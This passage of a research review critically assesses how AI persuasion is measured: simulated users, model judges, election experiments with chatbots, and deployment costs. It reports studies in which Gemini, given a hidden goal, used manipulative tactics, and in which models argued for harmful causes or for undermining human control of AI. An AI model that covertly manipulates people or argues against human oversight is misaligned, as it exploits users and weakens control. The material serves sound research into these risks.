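| Attempt test | How often a system tries to persuade | Systems that try more often also succeed more often |

### Predicting changes of mind on Reddit

The most direct test of simulated persuadees uses r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people award a delta to a reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the post's author and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

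Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa converts directly into accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + κ) / 2

The worst model was therefore right 54% of the time and the best 59%. A human judge would make mistakes too, since some authors never read a good reply or forget to award a delta, but even the best model was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

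The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. A developer could make the same arguments look more than twice as persuasive just by changing which model simulates the user.

Using several simulators doesn't solve this, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posts' authors. The models seem to share biases that people don't have. Replies that added new content were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. A chatbot that tailors its message by echoing what someone wrote could therefore do better with a simulated person than with a real one. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

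Research on simulated users in other settings has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through tasks with AI agents. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which role-playing models were more predictable and cooperative than people.

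### A simulator with linked beliefs

One response is to build a better simulated person. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, first tracked how real people's beliefs change during a conversation. Americans argued with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. One group of 44 moved only about 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then moved partway back.

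The researchers then built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities that depend on one another. For instance, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes it more likely that someone thinks social media make people stupid. The simulator handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and notes which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and whether it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
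2. A formula raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

GPT-5.4 used the transcripts and belief ratings to score how human each persuadee seemed. The Bayesian simulator scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and a plain language model playing a person scored 65. These scores are a model's judgment, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the simulator's final beliefs with those of real people.

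The Bayesian simulator seemed far more human than the plain model, but it was barely better at predicting people. Moore and colleagues surveyed 76 people about one claim and several related beliefs, started each simulator from similar beliefs, and measured how far its results were from those of a person they had held out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for the plain model. They treat this small difference as a pilot result.

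Both simulators had lower errors than the human reference of 0.151, but that reference is fairly easy to beat. People with the same starting beliefs end with different ones, so one person's final beliefs are a poor guide to another's. Neither simulator came close to the error expected from always predicting the group's average, which would be about 0.107 (0.151/√2) if the reference compares individuals and their final beliefs are normally distributed.

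The study's evidence against plain simulators is more convincing. The researchers wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. It ranked second of six persuaders against the plain simulator, ahead of four of the five commercial and open models tested, but last against the Bayesian simulator. In one conversation about internet censorship, it raised the plain simulator's agreement from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments hardly changed it.

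Last place is surely the more plausible result for a persuader that offers no arguments. But the human participants talked only with GPT-5, which was not one of the six persuaders, so the study can't show whether the Bayesian simulator ranked the other five correctly.

### Personas with a past

*A Thousand Faces* tries to make simulated people realistic by giving them reasons for their views. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of two people who both find camping exhausting. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first but not the second.

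The researchers had AI agents write 1,000 personas, five for each of 200 topics, using fact-checking articles and other sources. Each persona has an identity, past experiences, trusted sources and grounds for changing its mind. A language model plays the persona, and another model, which doesn't see this background, tries to persuade it within seven rounds. A judge counts the attempt as a success only if the persona fully accepts the target position.

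The researchers compared three methods of persuasion, with DeepSeek as the persuader throughout. The columns show which model played the persona and judged the result:

| Method | DeepSeek | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write each message directly | 19.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% |
| Infer the persona's beliefs and desires first | 21.5% | 34.5% | 6.1% |
| Keep updating an estimate of the persona's stance | 37.4% | 48.9% | 10.0% |

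The three methods rank the same way in every column, so the benchmark looks promising for comparing methods. The success rates are less consistent, since the best method persuaded about half of the personas in one column and a tenth in another.

Most of the evidence for the personas' realism concerns whether they stay in character. In one test, the supplied background supported 85% of what the personas claimed about themselves, compared with 62% for an older benchmark. Three graduate students also found the personas' reasons easier to identify. But a persona can stay in character and still not predict what would change a real person's mind. Zhuang and colleagues had people rate the dialogues but didn't measure whether the same arguments persuaded people with similar histories.

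Even the simulators disagreed about who would give way. In a separate test, three models played the same persona and answered the same message after the same conversation. They agreed on whether the persona fully accepted the argument in 89% to 96% of cases, but mostly because they nearly always refused. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano, chance alone would give 88.76% agreement, and the observed figure was 89.42%:

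κ = (0.8942 − 0.8876) / (1 − 0.8876) ≈ 0.06

The other two pairs of models reached 0.09 and 0.16. Whether a given argument persuades a given persona therefore depends heavily on which model simulates that persona.

Chance also affects whether a simulated person is persuaded. With the most successful method and DeepSeek simulating the personas, 55.5% of personas gave different final answers across three repeated conversations. If all personas had been equally easy to persuade, about 70% would have given different answers (1 − 0.374³ − 0.626³). The backgrounds and topics therefore make some difference, but a test of personality tailoring requires knowing reliably which person responds to which message.

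### More manipulation with simulated participants

A simulated participant can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues supplemented their human experiments with dialogues in which a language model played the participant, with instructions to be either well informed or ignorant, and either resistant or compliant. The same kind of automated judge then counted Gemini's manipulative tactics.

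| Gemini's instructions | Replies with manipulative tactics, real people | Replies with manipulative tactics, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulated dialogues gave the right order but more than doubled both rates. The researchers think this was probably because real and simulated participants converse differently. A simulated participant told to keep challenging the chatbot may provoke more pressure than a paid volunteer who types short answers. They also note that simulation allowed more adversarial prompts than they could use on people, so different instructions may account for some of the gap.

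A developer could use such dialogues to find out which instructions make a model more manipulative, but it would be a mistake to report 64.5% as the rate users would encounter.

### Model judges and actual sales

A model judge scores a message or conversation rather than simulating a change of mind, so its scores need to track how real people respond.

Judges can learn to do this, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed when they trained a reward model on people's measured changes of opinion. But most judges are ordinary language models given scoring instructions and no such training.

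Model judges are especially poor at fine distinctions. Kowal and colleagues told models to argue with a specified intensity and asked GPT-4o to identify it. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time with two levels but only 2% of the time with 100, and it chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. Requiring an exact match on a 100-point scale is harsh, and an argument's intensity isn't the same as its persuasiveness. Still, a difference between scores of 83 and 86 from such a judge means very little.

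*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked a model judge's scores against real purchases. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 conversations on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. The conversations were between a Chinese matchmaking company's human sales staff and parents who wanted to find partners for their adult children, and 25 of them had led to a sale.

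The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with sales (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.49). Discovering what the customer needed (0.37) and judging when to push or pause (0.35) were most strongly associated with sales, while remembering earlier parts of the conversation had almost no association (0.02). A scoring scheme that rewards memory would therefore give higher scores to a chatbot that keeps mentioning personal details, whether or not this helps it sell.

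This is encouraging for some uses of judges, but the judge scored conversations that had already taken place rather than predicting their outcomes. A customer's growing enthusiasm may therefore have made the salesperson look better. The scores also measured the quality of the conversation rather than its persuasiveness.

About 0.5% of conversations on the platform led to a sale, compared with 42% in the sample. If the scores separated buyers from non-buyers as well across the platform as they did in the sample, the better-scoring half of conversations would have a sales rate of about 0.8%. Scores like that could help a company train its staff, but the company couldn't use them to determine whether a particular conversation had worked.

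Such checks can easily mislead when the conversations being compared are selected differently, as happened in a pilot with 14 conversations. The researchers took the human staff's conversations from completed sales but chose those of the company's AI agent for high engagement. The AI agent tended to score higher than the staff but sold nothing, so better scores seemed to go with worse results. When the researchers studied only human staff, higher scores went with more sales.

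### Testing whether a model tries to persuade

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures whether a model tries to persuade, so it doesn't require predicting how people would react. A model is told to persuade a simulated person who disagrees, on one of 600 topics ranging from harmless facts to mass murder. GPT-4o then labels each message as an attempt or not. A message counts as an attempt if it appears meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Another model identifies refusals.

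Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages themselves. GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. On the most harmful topics, agreement was 77%. The sample left out clear refusals and deliberately included many of the rarer non-attempts, so agreement on ordinary test results is probably higher. When five different judges rated the same conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics varied from 56% to 65%. The test can therefore detect large differences between models, but it can't reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points.

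It also revealed a gap in safeguards that persuasion scores would not have shown. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. In their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused.

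The realism of the simulated person matters less here because its change of mind isn't counted as a result, but Gemini's behaviour with simulated participants shows that realism still matters somewhat. A high attempt rate also isn't evidence of a large effect on people, since Gemini's extra manipulative tactics made little difference to opinions on policy.

The test also covers only persuasion on request. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) argues that research on models' persuasive strategies has focused on explicit instructions to persuade and overlooked everyday conversations. A chatbot could refuse to recruit for extremists and still nudge its users towards its own opinions when they ask for advice.

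### When one model plays every part

Simulation is particularly risky for testing personality-based persuasion. Suppose a researcher has one language model do all of the following:

1. It invents Anna, an anxious accountant, and writes her chat messages.
2. It reads the messages and infers that she is high in neuroticism.
3. It writes a reassuring sales pitch for an anxious person.
4. It plays Anna, who finds the pitch reassuring and agrees to buy.
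5. It judges the conversation a success.

Every step uses the same associations between anxiety, language and reassurance. The model detects Anna's anxiety because it wrote her messages to sound anxious, and the simulated Anna likes the pitch because the model associates anxiety with liking reassurance. The experiment would succeed even if real anxious accountants wrote like everyone else and disliked the pitch.

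Errors in the trait's effect (b) and the profile's accuracy (r) multiply, because the average gain in the simple model of tailoring is 0.80 × b × r. Suppose the simulation has b = 5 points and r = 0.9, while the true values are b = 0.5 and r = 0.117, as with the plain assistant. The simulated gain is 3.6 points, and the real gain is about 0.05. The simulation overstates b tenfold and r nearly eightfold, so it overstates the gain more than seventyfold.

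The existing benchmarks don't do exactly this, but they do parts of it. In the test of whether personas stay in character, DeepSeek processed the background material, played both speakers and evaluated the conversation. In the main comparison, DeepSeek's personas were not the easiest for DeepSeek to persuade, so using the same model for persuader and persona doesn't always inflate success. On the three older benchmarks, DeepSeek's personas were the easiest for it to persuade when it used the simplest method. They may be easier to persuade with arguments from the same model, or they may just be more agreeable. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing other models as persuaders too.

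A simulator's design can also predetermine the result. Moore and colleagues gave each Bayesian persuadee a susceptibility to logic, emotion or authority. Matching the appeal to that susceptibility would work on these persuadees because of the update formula. In the human conversations, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion on average, and appeals to logic or emotion had no clear association with it. Those results are correlational and come from only 32 people, though the researchers found the same pattern for authority in 750 earlier debates.

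Using a different model for each role removes the most obvious form of circularity, but the models still share habits. The messages and trait scores should therefore come from real people, and real people should decide whether the pitch works.

### Where substitutes are useful

Simulated persuadees are most useful for deciding what to test on people. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, and their simulated effects correlate at 0.3 with their real ones. The best version in simulation will score about 1.87 standard deviations above the simulated average, but its expected real effect is only 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations above the real average. It is still a better candidate for a human trial than a version picked at random. The 0.3 is hypothetical, because neither *A Thousand Faces* nor the Bayesian study measured this correlation.

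The same simulation would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe. A weak simulator can flag a harmless model, but it can just as easily miss a persuasive one, which is the worse mistake.

Model judges can sort thousands of conversations so that people read the most worrying ones first, and they can count clear examples of a tactic. To estimate persuasion uplift from their scores, researchers need to check the scores against measured changes in people in the same kind of conversation. Attempt tests suit the narrower job of checking whether safeguards stop a model from arguing for something harmful. Even if a model makes no attempt on 100 topics, its true attempt rate on similar topics could be as high as about 3%.

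None of these substitutes for human participants can yet measure the tailoring effect. The effect was less than half a point out of 100 in the largest human experiments, while replacing one simulated persuadee with another changed the success rate by almost 40 percentage points.

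## How do the comparison group and the outcome measure change the result?

Even in a test on real people, the same conversation can produce an uplift of 2 points or 16, depending on what the comparison group gets and what counts as persuasion.

### One conversation, six comparisons

In the sugar tax example, people started at an average of 50 and ended at 62 after a chatbot argued for the tax. Suppose the experimenter also recruits six comparison groups, all of which start at 50:

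| What the comparison group does | Final average | Uplift | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question twice, with no message | 52 | 10 | Is the chatbot better than doing nothing? |
| Talks with the chatbot about something else | 54 | 8 | How much does discussing the tax add to having a chat? |
| Discusses the tax with the same chatbot, which has no side | 56 | 6 | How much does the persuasive goal add? |
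| Reads a text with the same facts | 58 | 4 | How much does conversation add to the facts? |
| Talks with a human persuader | 60 | 2 | Is the chatbot better than a person? |
| Talks with a chatbot that argues against the tax | 46 | 16 | How far apart can two rival chatbots push people? |

A campaign manager who already sends leaflets cares about the 4 points, because voters would get the facts anyway. Someone who worries that a company might secretly tell its chatbot to promote the tax cares about the 6 points, because people would ask the chatbot about the tax anyway. Detecting the 2-point advantage over a human would also take about 25 times as many participants as detecting the 10-point advantage over no message.

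It is hard to write a text with exactly the same facts as a chatbot conversation, because the chatbot's facts depend on what each person says. One solution is to show each reader the transcript of somebody else's conversation. The cards in Google DeepMind's experiments were a looser substitute.

When a chatbot is compared with human persuaders, the result depends a lot on which humans are used. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), participants took an online quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed Claude's steering more often than the human persuaders', whether it led to right or wrong answers.

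This outcome is more convincing than a rating because wrong answers cost participants money. But the human persuaders were other online participants, not professional negotiators or campaigners, and a weaker human baseline makes the same chatbot look better. People may also defer to an AI on quiz questions because they expect it to know the answer. That expectation wouldn't help it much in an argument about abortion.

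### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

The best-known experiments on AI and elections use the comparison in the last row of the table. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. Then they exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump, and answered the main questions again.

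The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around those countries' 2025 elections. None of the three experiments had a group that talked with a neutral chatbot or got no message. The table shows the difference between the two chatbots' groups after the conversations, with 95% intervals in brackets. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.

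| Difference between the two chatbots' groups | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference, in points out of 100 | 2.9 (2.0–3.7) | 10.0 (7.5–12.6) | 9.9 (6.7–13.2) |
| Stated vote for the more left-wing candidate, in percentage points | 3.1 (1.7–4.4) | 8.4 (5.1–11.8) | 9.5 (4.5–14.4) |
| Stated vote for the more right-wing candidate, in percentage points | 2.2 (1.0–3.4) | 9.8 (6.7–12.9) | 6.3 (2.2–10.3) |

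If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the difference in preference, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. Americans' stated votes roughly fit this estimate. Those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot became 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, and those who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot became 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump.

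*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the paper, reports that a conversation raised support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points, compared with a shift in vote choices of less than one percentage point from political advertising. The chatbot figure may be about right for people who initially opposed the candidate, since they moved more than supporters did. As an average for everyone, though, it appears to treat the difference between two chatbots arguing for opposite sides as the effect of one. The American results still suggest a larger effect than that of a typical advertisement, but by much less than the commentary's comparison implies.

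A smaller experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts used two kinds of comparison. Participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot in favour of the measure ended 14.8 points higher than those who talked with a control chatbot. Strong supporters ended 5.6 points lower when the chatbot argued against it. People in the middle talked with a chatbot that argued for or against the measure, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. That difference is the largest of the three, but it combines the effects of two chatbots, which average 11.4 points each.

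Nobody knows why the effects were so much smaller in the American presidential election. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, that the number of parties might matter, and that the American chatbots may have sent conflicting messages because the researchers had told them both to win opponents over and to discourage them from voting.

### Removing one ingredient

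Another useful control is the same chatbot with one part of its approach removed. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the difference between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

One reviewer objected to this test in the published peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The instructions also banned counterevidence and critical thinking, and the reviewer doubted that a chatbot following them could say anything meaningful. The researchers replied with samples. In one, the chatbot compares the economy to a garden and the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a skilled gardener. The samples are coherent but vague and rather tedious, and some of the lost persuasion may come from that rather than from the missing facts.

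In Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots to make arguments that would appeal to all voters instead of personalising them. This reduced the difference by 1.6 points, or about 0.8 per chatbot, but the change was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.9). Lin and colleagues are right that a chatbot can be very persuasive without personalising its arguments. But their data can't show that personalisation adds nothing, because the experiment couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one in the large British experiments.

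### Opinions, votes and money

The reviewers also questioned the 0-to-100 scale. A score of 80 could mean strong liking for Trump or strong dislike of Harris, and making people weigh one candidate against the other might inflate the effect. One reviewer added that moving a committed supporter from 100 to 98 makes no practical difference.

The researchers answered both points with people's stated votes. The vote question let people choose a third candidate or not vote, and their answers shifted about as much as their ratings on the scale. This addresses the worry about the scale well, but people answered both questions in the same survey, minutes after the conversation.

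The researchers deliberately didn't measure actual votes. They told participants before the election that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, so as not to influence the election result. Responsible experimenters will nearly always have to do something similar, so they mostly can't measure the most important outcome in this field.

A third objection was that the paper tested many outcomes and subgroups, so some results could be flukes. The researchers first argued that they didn't need to correct for this because they had registered their main predictions in advance. When they later added a correction, the only comparison that lost statistical significance was between how far strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics moved.

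The effects on intentions to vote differed from the effects on preferences. The American chatbots raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points compared with the rival chatbot, but they didn't lower opponents' likelihood, even though they had instructions to do so.

Other outcome measures also have problems. Counting flipped opinions, as Google DeepMind's experiments did, misses large shifts that stop short of the midpoint. How much people spend depends on whose money it is. Saying what they would pay for a weekend in Rome costs them nothing, and giving up the 10-cent bonuses in the cancer charity experiments cost them very little. Observed behaviour, such as signing a petition, is the most convincing measure, but it also depends on things besides opinion, such as how much effort signing takes.

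### When people trust a chatbot less but give it more

Ratings of how persuasive a message is are the easiest outcome to collect, but they may be the least informative. O'Keefe (2018), in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, gathered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both the ratings and the actual effects. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in about 58% of pairs, only slightly better than guessing. Some of the mismatches must be due to chance, because a small experiment can easily put two similar messages in the wrong order. Even so, the result weakens the evidence for personality matching, much of which comes from such ratings.

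People's impressions of the chatbot can also mislead. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the EU talk for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

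Participants rated the pessimistic chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking with them, but tended to donate slightly more to them. The difference in donations was borderline (P = 0.05) and explained about 1% of the variation. Genç and colleagues call it marginal in their results but overstate it in their discussion by writing that people donated "significantly more". Overall, donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbot versions.

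Individuals who trusted their chatbot more did give more. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37. If the ratings drove the donations, pessimism should therefore have reduced them by

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

but they went up if anything. A likely explanation is that people who care about wildlife both like the chatbot more and give more, whichever version they meet. Participants also rated the chatbot after deciding on their donation, so some may have given it good marks to justify their generosity.

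A developer who picked the version with the best ratings would have chosen an optimistic one, but there was no sign that it raised more money. Every chatbot asked for a donation, so the experiment can't show how much any version raised compared with no appeal. The €10 was also virtual, so participants gave up no real money by donating.

### Pleasing the experimenter and answering twice

Comparing two chatbots that support opposing candidates doesn't remove demand effects. After a chatbot has praised a candidate for eight minutes, most people can guess what the experimenter is testing. Those who want to please the experimenter will move towards the candidate their chatbot supports, which widens the difference between the two groups. Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, which may have made the aim less obvious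 at the start.

The evidence suggests that experimenter demand effects are usually modest. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told participants in 11 standard tasks which result the researchers expected. This shifted behaviour by about 0.13 standard deviations on average, and by much more when the researchers openly asked for a favour. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. This didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis didn't change them consistently.

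On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points. That couldn't explain the 14.8 points in Massachusetts, but it is as large as the American presidential result. Neither study involved conversations with a chatbot, which might create more pressure to agree than a written question does. Such pressure should distort the tailoring effect less, because both groups hear a chatbot argue for the same position and should feel it about equally. That no longer holds if the chatbot's remarks reveal that it has a profile of the person.

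Asking the same question before and after a conversation could also hide real persuasion, because people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared experiments that asked twice with experiments that asked once. Across six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results, but the results from asking twice were considerably more precise.

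That reassurance applies to comparisons between groups. Changes within one group are less trustworthy because people whose first answer was unusually extreme tend to give a less extreme one next time (regression to the mean). In Massachusetts, the published regression model implies that an opponent who started at 0 would be at about 6.7 after talking with the control chatbot.

In the Canadian experiment, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot among Carney supporters who weren't already certain to vote. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had said 100%, whose answers couldn't go any higher. Across all Carney supporters, those who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot ended only 0.5 points above those who talked with the rival one, and the difference was not significant. Lin and colleagues attribute similar falls in Poland to regression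 to the mean, but the same process probably also produced part of the Canadian rise, which they present as an effect of the chatbot.

### People who leave

Suppose a chatbot annoys a tenth of its participants so much that they close the window. Their support for the sugar tax would have fallen by 10 points, while support among the rest rises by 12. The experimenter sees an average rise of 12 points among those who stay, but the average across all participants would be 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8.

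In the election experiments, about 6% of Americans, 10% of Canadians and 11% of Poles dropped out between the first questions and the end. The rates did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Even with equal dropout rates, the remaining groups could have different starting preferences if the pro-Harris chatbot drove away Trump supporters and the pro-Trump chatbot drove away Harris supporters. The researchers therefore compared the starting preferences of the Americans who stayed. The two groups differed by about 2 points, which was not significant, and the analysis also adjusts for starting preference.

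This makes a serious bias unlikely, though the most stubborn people on each side could still have left. A reviewer asked at what point people gave up, but the researchers couldn't tell because their software didn't save unfinished conversations.

### What remains after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again an average of 41 days later, and 84% answered. They reported that about a third of the effect remained, but this figure depends on how one calculates it.

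Their main method doesn't compare the two chatbots' groups. Instead, it fits this formula to everyone's answers:

change after a month = b₀ + b₁ × (change right after the conversation) + b₂ × (starting score)

The researchers estimated b₁ at 0.34, which they interpret as 34% of the effect persisting. The estimate fell to 0.25 when they assumed that the people who didn't come back had returned to their starting opinions. They prefer estimating b₁ to comparing the groups because it has more statistical power, and they support this method with simulations.

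The trouble is that b₁ counts every change, including changes the chatbot didn't cause. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody and people's real opinions stay the same, but their answers wobble a little each time. The second answer then contains extra information about the person's real opinion and helps to predict the third. If any two answers correlate at ρ, the formula gives

b₁ = ρ / (1 + ρ)

In the American data, answers before and after the conversation correlated at roughly 0.97, which would give b₁ ≈ 0.49. The method could therefore estimate that half of the effect persisted when there was no effect. This problem couldn't show up in the simulations because the simulated people's first two answers had no random error.

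Comparing the two groups directly avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original difference remained, or about 0.75 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 percentage points, almost as large as on the first day, but the difference for Trump had disappeared. This is more likely to be due to chance than to a chatbot effect that lasted for only one candidate.

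The claim that a third of the effect lasts a month may still be about right, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a slightly larger share for GPT-4o. Persistence is also some evidence against demand effects, because people have less reason to please an experimenter a month later. But nobody has convincingly shown that the effect persists in a presidential election. Persistence would be even harder to show for tailoring. If the 0.43 points that personalisation added in Britain faded at a similar rate, about 0.15 points would remain after a month, and detecting that would take roughly eight times as many people as detecting the original effect.

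## Do effects found in experiments carry over to deployed chat systems?

Researchers measured nearly all the effects described so far in volunteers they paid to talk with a chatbot, usually about a subject the researchers chose. People who open ChatGPT at home have their own reasons, and most want help with something. An effect of 10 points in an experiment could shrink to almost nothing when averaged over a population in which hardly anyone has that kind of conversation. It could also grow in people who consult the same chatbot every day.

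### Five differences from ordinary use

| In most experiments | In ordinary use | Likely bias in the experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| People must talk with the chatbot to get paid | They can ignore it or leave | Too high |
| Researchers assign the topic | People bring their own questions | Unclear |
| The chatbot has instructions to persuade | It usually has none | Too high |
| There is one session | People may return for months | Too low if effects build up |
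| Nobody argues the other side | Friends, news and other chatbots may do so | Too high |

Assigned topics could inflate the effect because people often know little about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments where AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argued for British policies. The AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But someone who asks a chatbot about a policy before an election may be more open to its answer than a volunteer who has to discuss the policy. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, reported using one for political information.

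Instructing a chatbot to persuade changes how it behaves. With simulated users, Gemini used far fewer manipulative tactics when it had no side to argue for. But the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes that talking with AI can shift people's views, and their confidence in those views, even when persuasion isn't the system's explicit aim.

There is little direct evidence on how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect a rival source would undo. In the contest with the debaters, the AI and the humans argued for the same positions to different people, so no participant heard a rebuttal. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Opposing arguments and forgetting may each have caused some of that fall.

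### What it costs to start a conversation

The requirement to talk is probably the most important of the five differences. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

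Chen and colleagues first ran an ordinary experiment on 5,198 people. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. Others discussed this policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of each increase remained five weeks later.

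A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared conversations with a newer Claude model to real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements worked about as well as the conversations, and slightly better when the researchers measured agreement on the full five-point scale.

The researchers then tried to find people who would talk with the chatbot outside an experiment. They placed advertisements on Meta's social networks, first with no reward and then with an offer of $1. For comparison, they calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and of showing video advertisements on YouTube. The cost of gaining one supporter is

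cost per supporter = cost per person exposed ÷ lasting effect per person

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 invitation on Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

On these figures the chatbot is cheaper, but only because the researchers reduced the advertisement's effect to 1% of its experimental value and left the chatbot's unchanged. The 1% was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the advertisement's effect would survive on YouTube. With the median answer, 14%, a supporter gained through YouTube costs about $7. The advertisement is cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it keeps more than about 2% of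 its experimental effect.

A smaller reduction for the chatbot is reasonable, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention, while someone watching an advertisement may look away. But making no reduction at all is too generous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. The $53 figure also includes people who wrote only one message, and counting only those who wrote at least two would raise it to about $73.

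"Supporter" here means someone who agrees with a policy in a survey. Chen and colleagues sometimes write "vote" instead, which overstates what they measured.

### An estimate for a million people

The two-step approach gives a simple formula for the effect on a population:

extra supporters = people reached × share who talk × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, if a campaign shows the advertisement to a million people, about 8,800 will have a conversation. If the conversations are as effective as in the experiment, about 1,150 of these people will change their minds, and about 440 will still support the policy five weeks later because of the conversation. The average effect across the million people at five weeks is 0.04 points, about 1/300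 of the immediate effect in the experiment.

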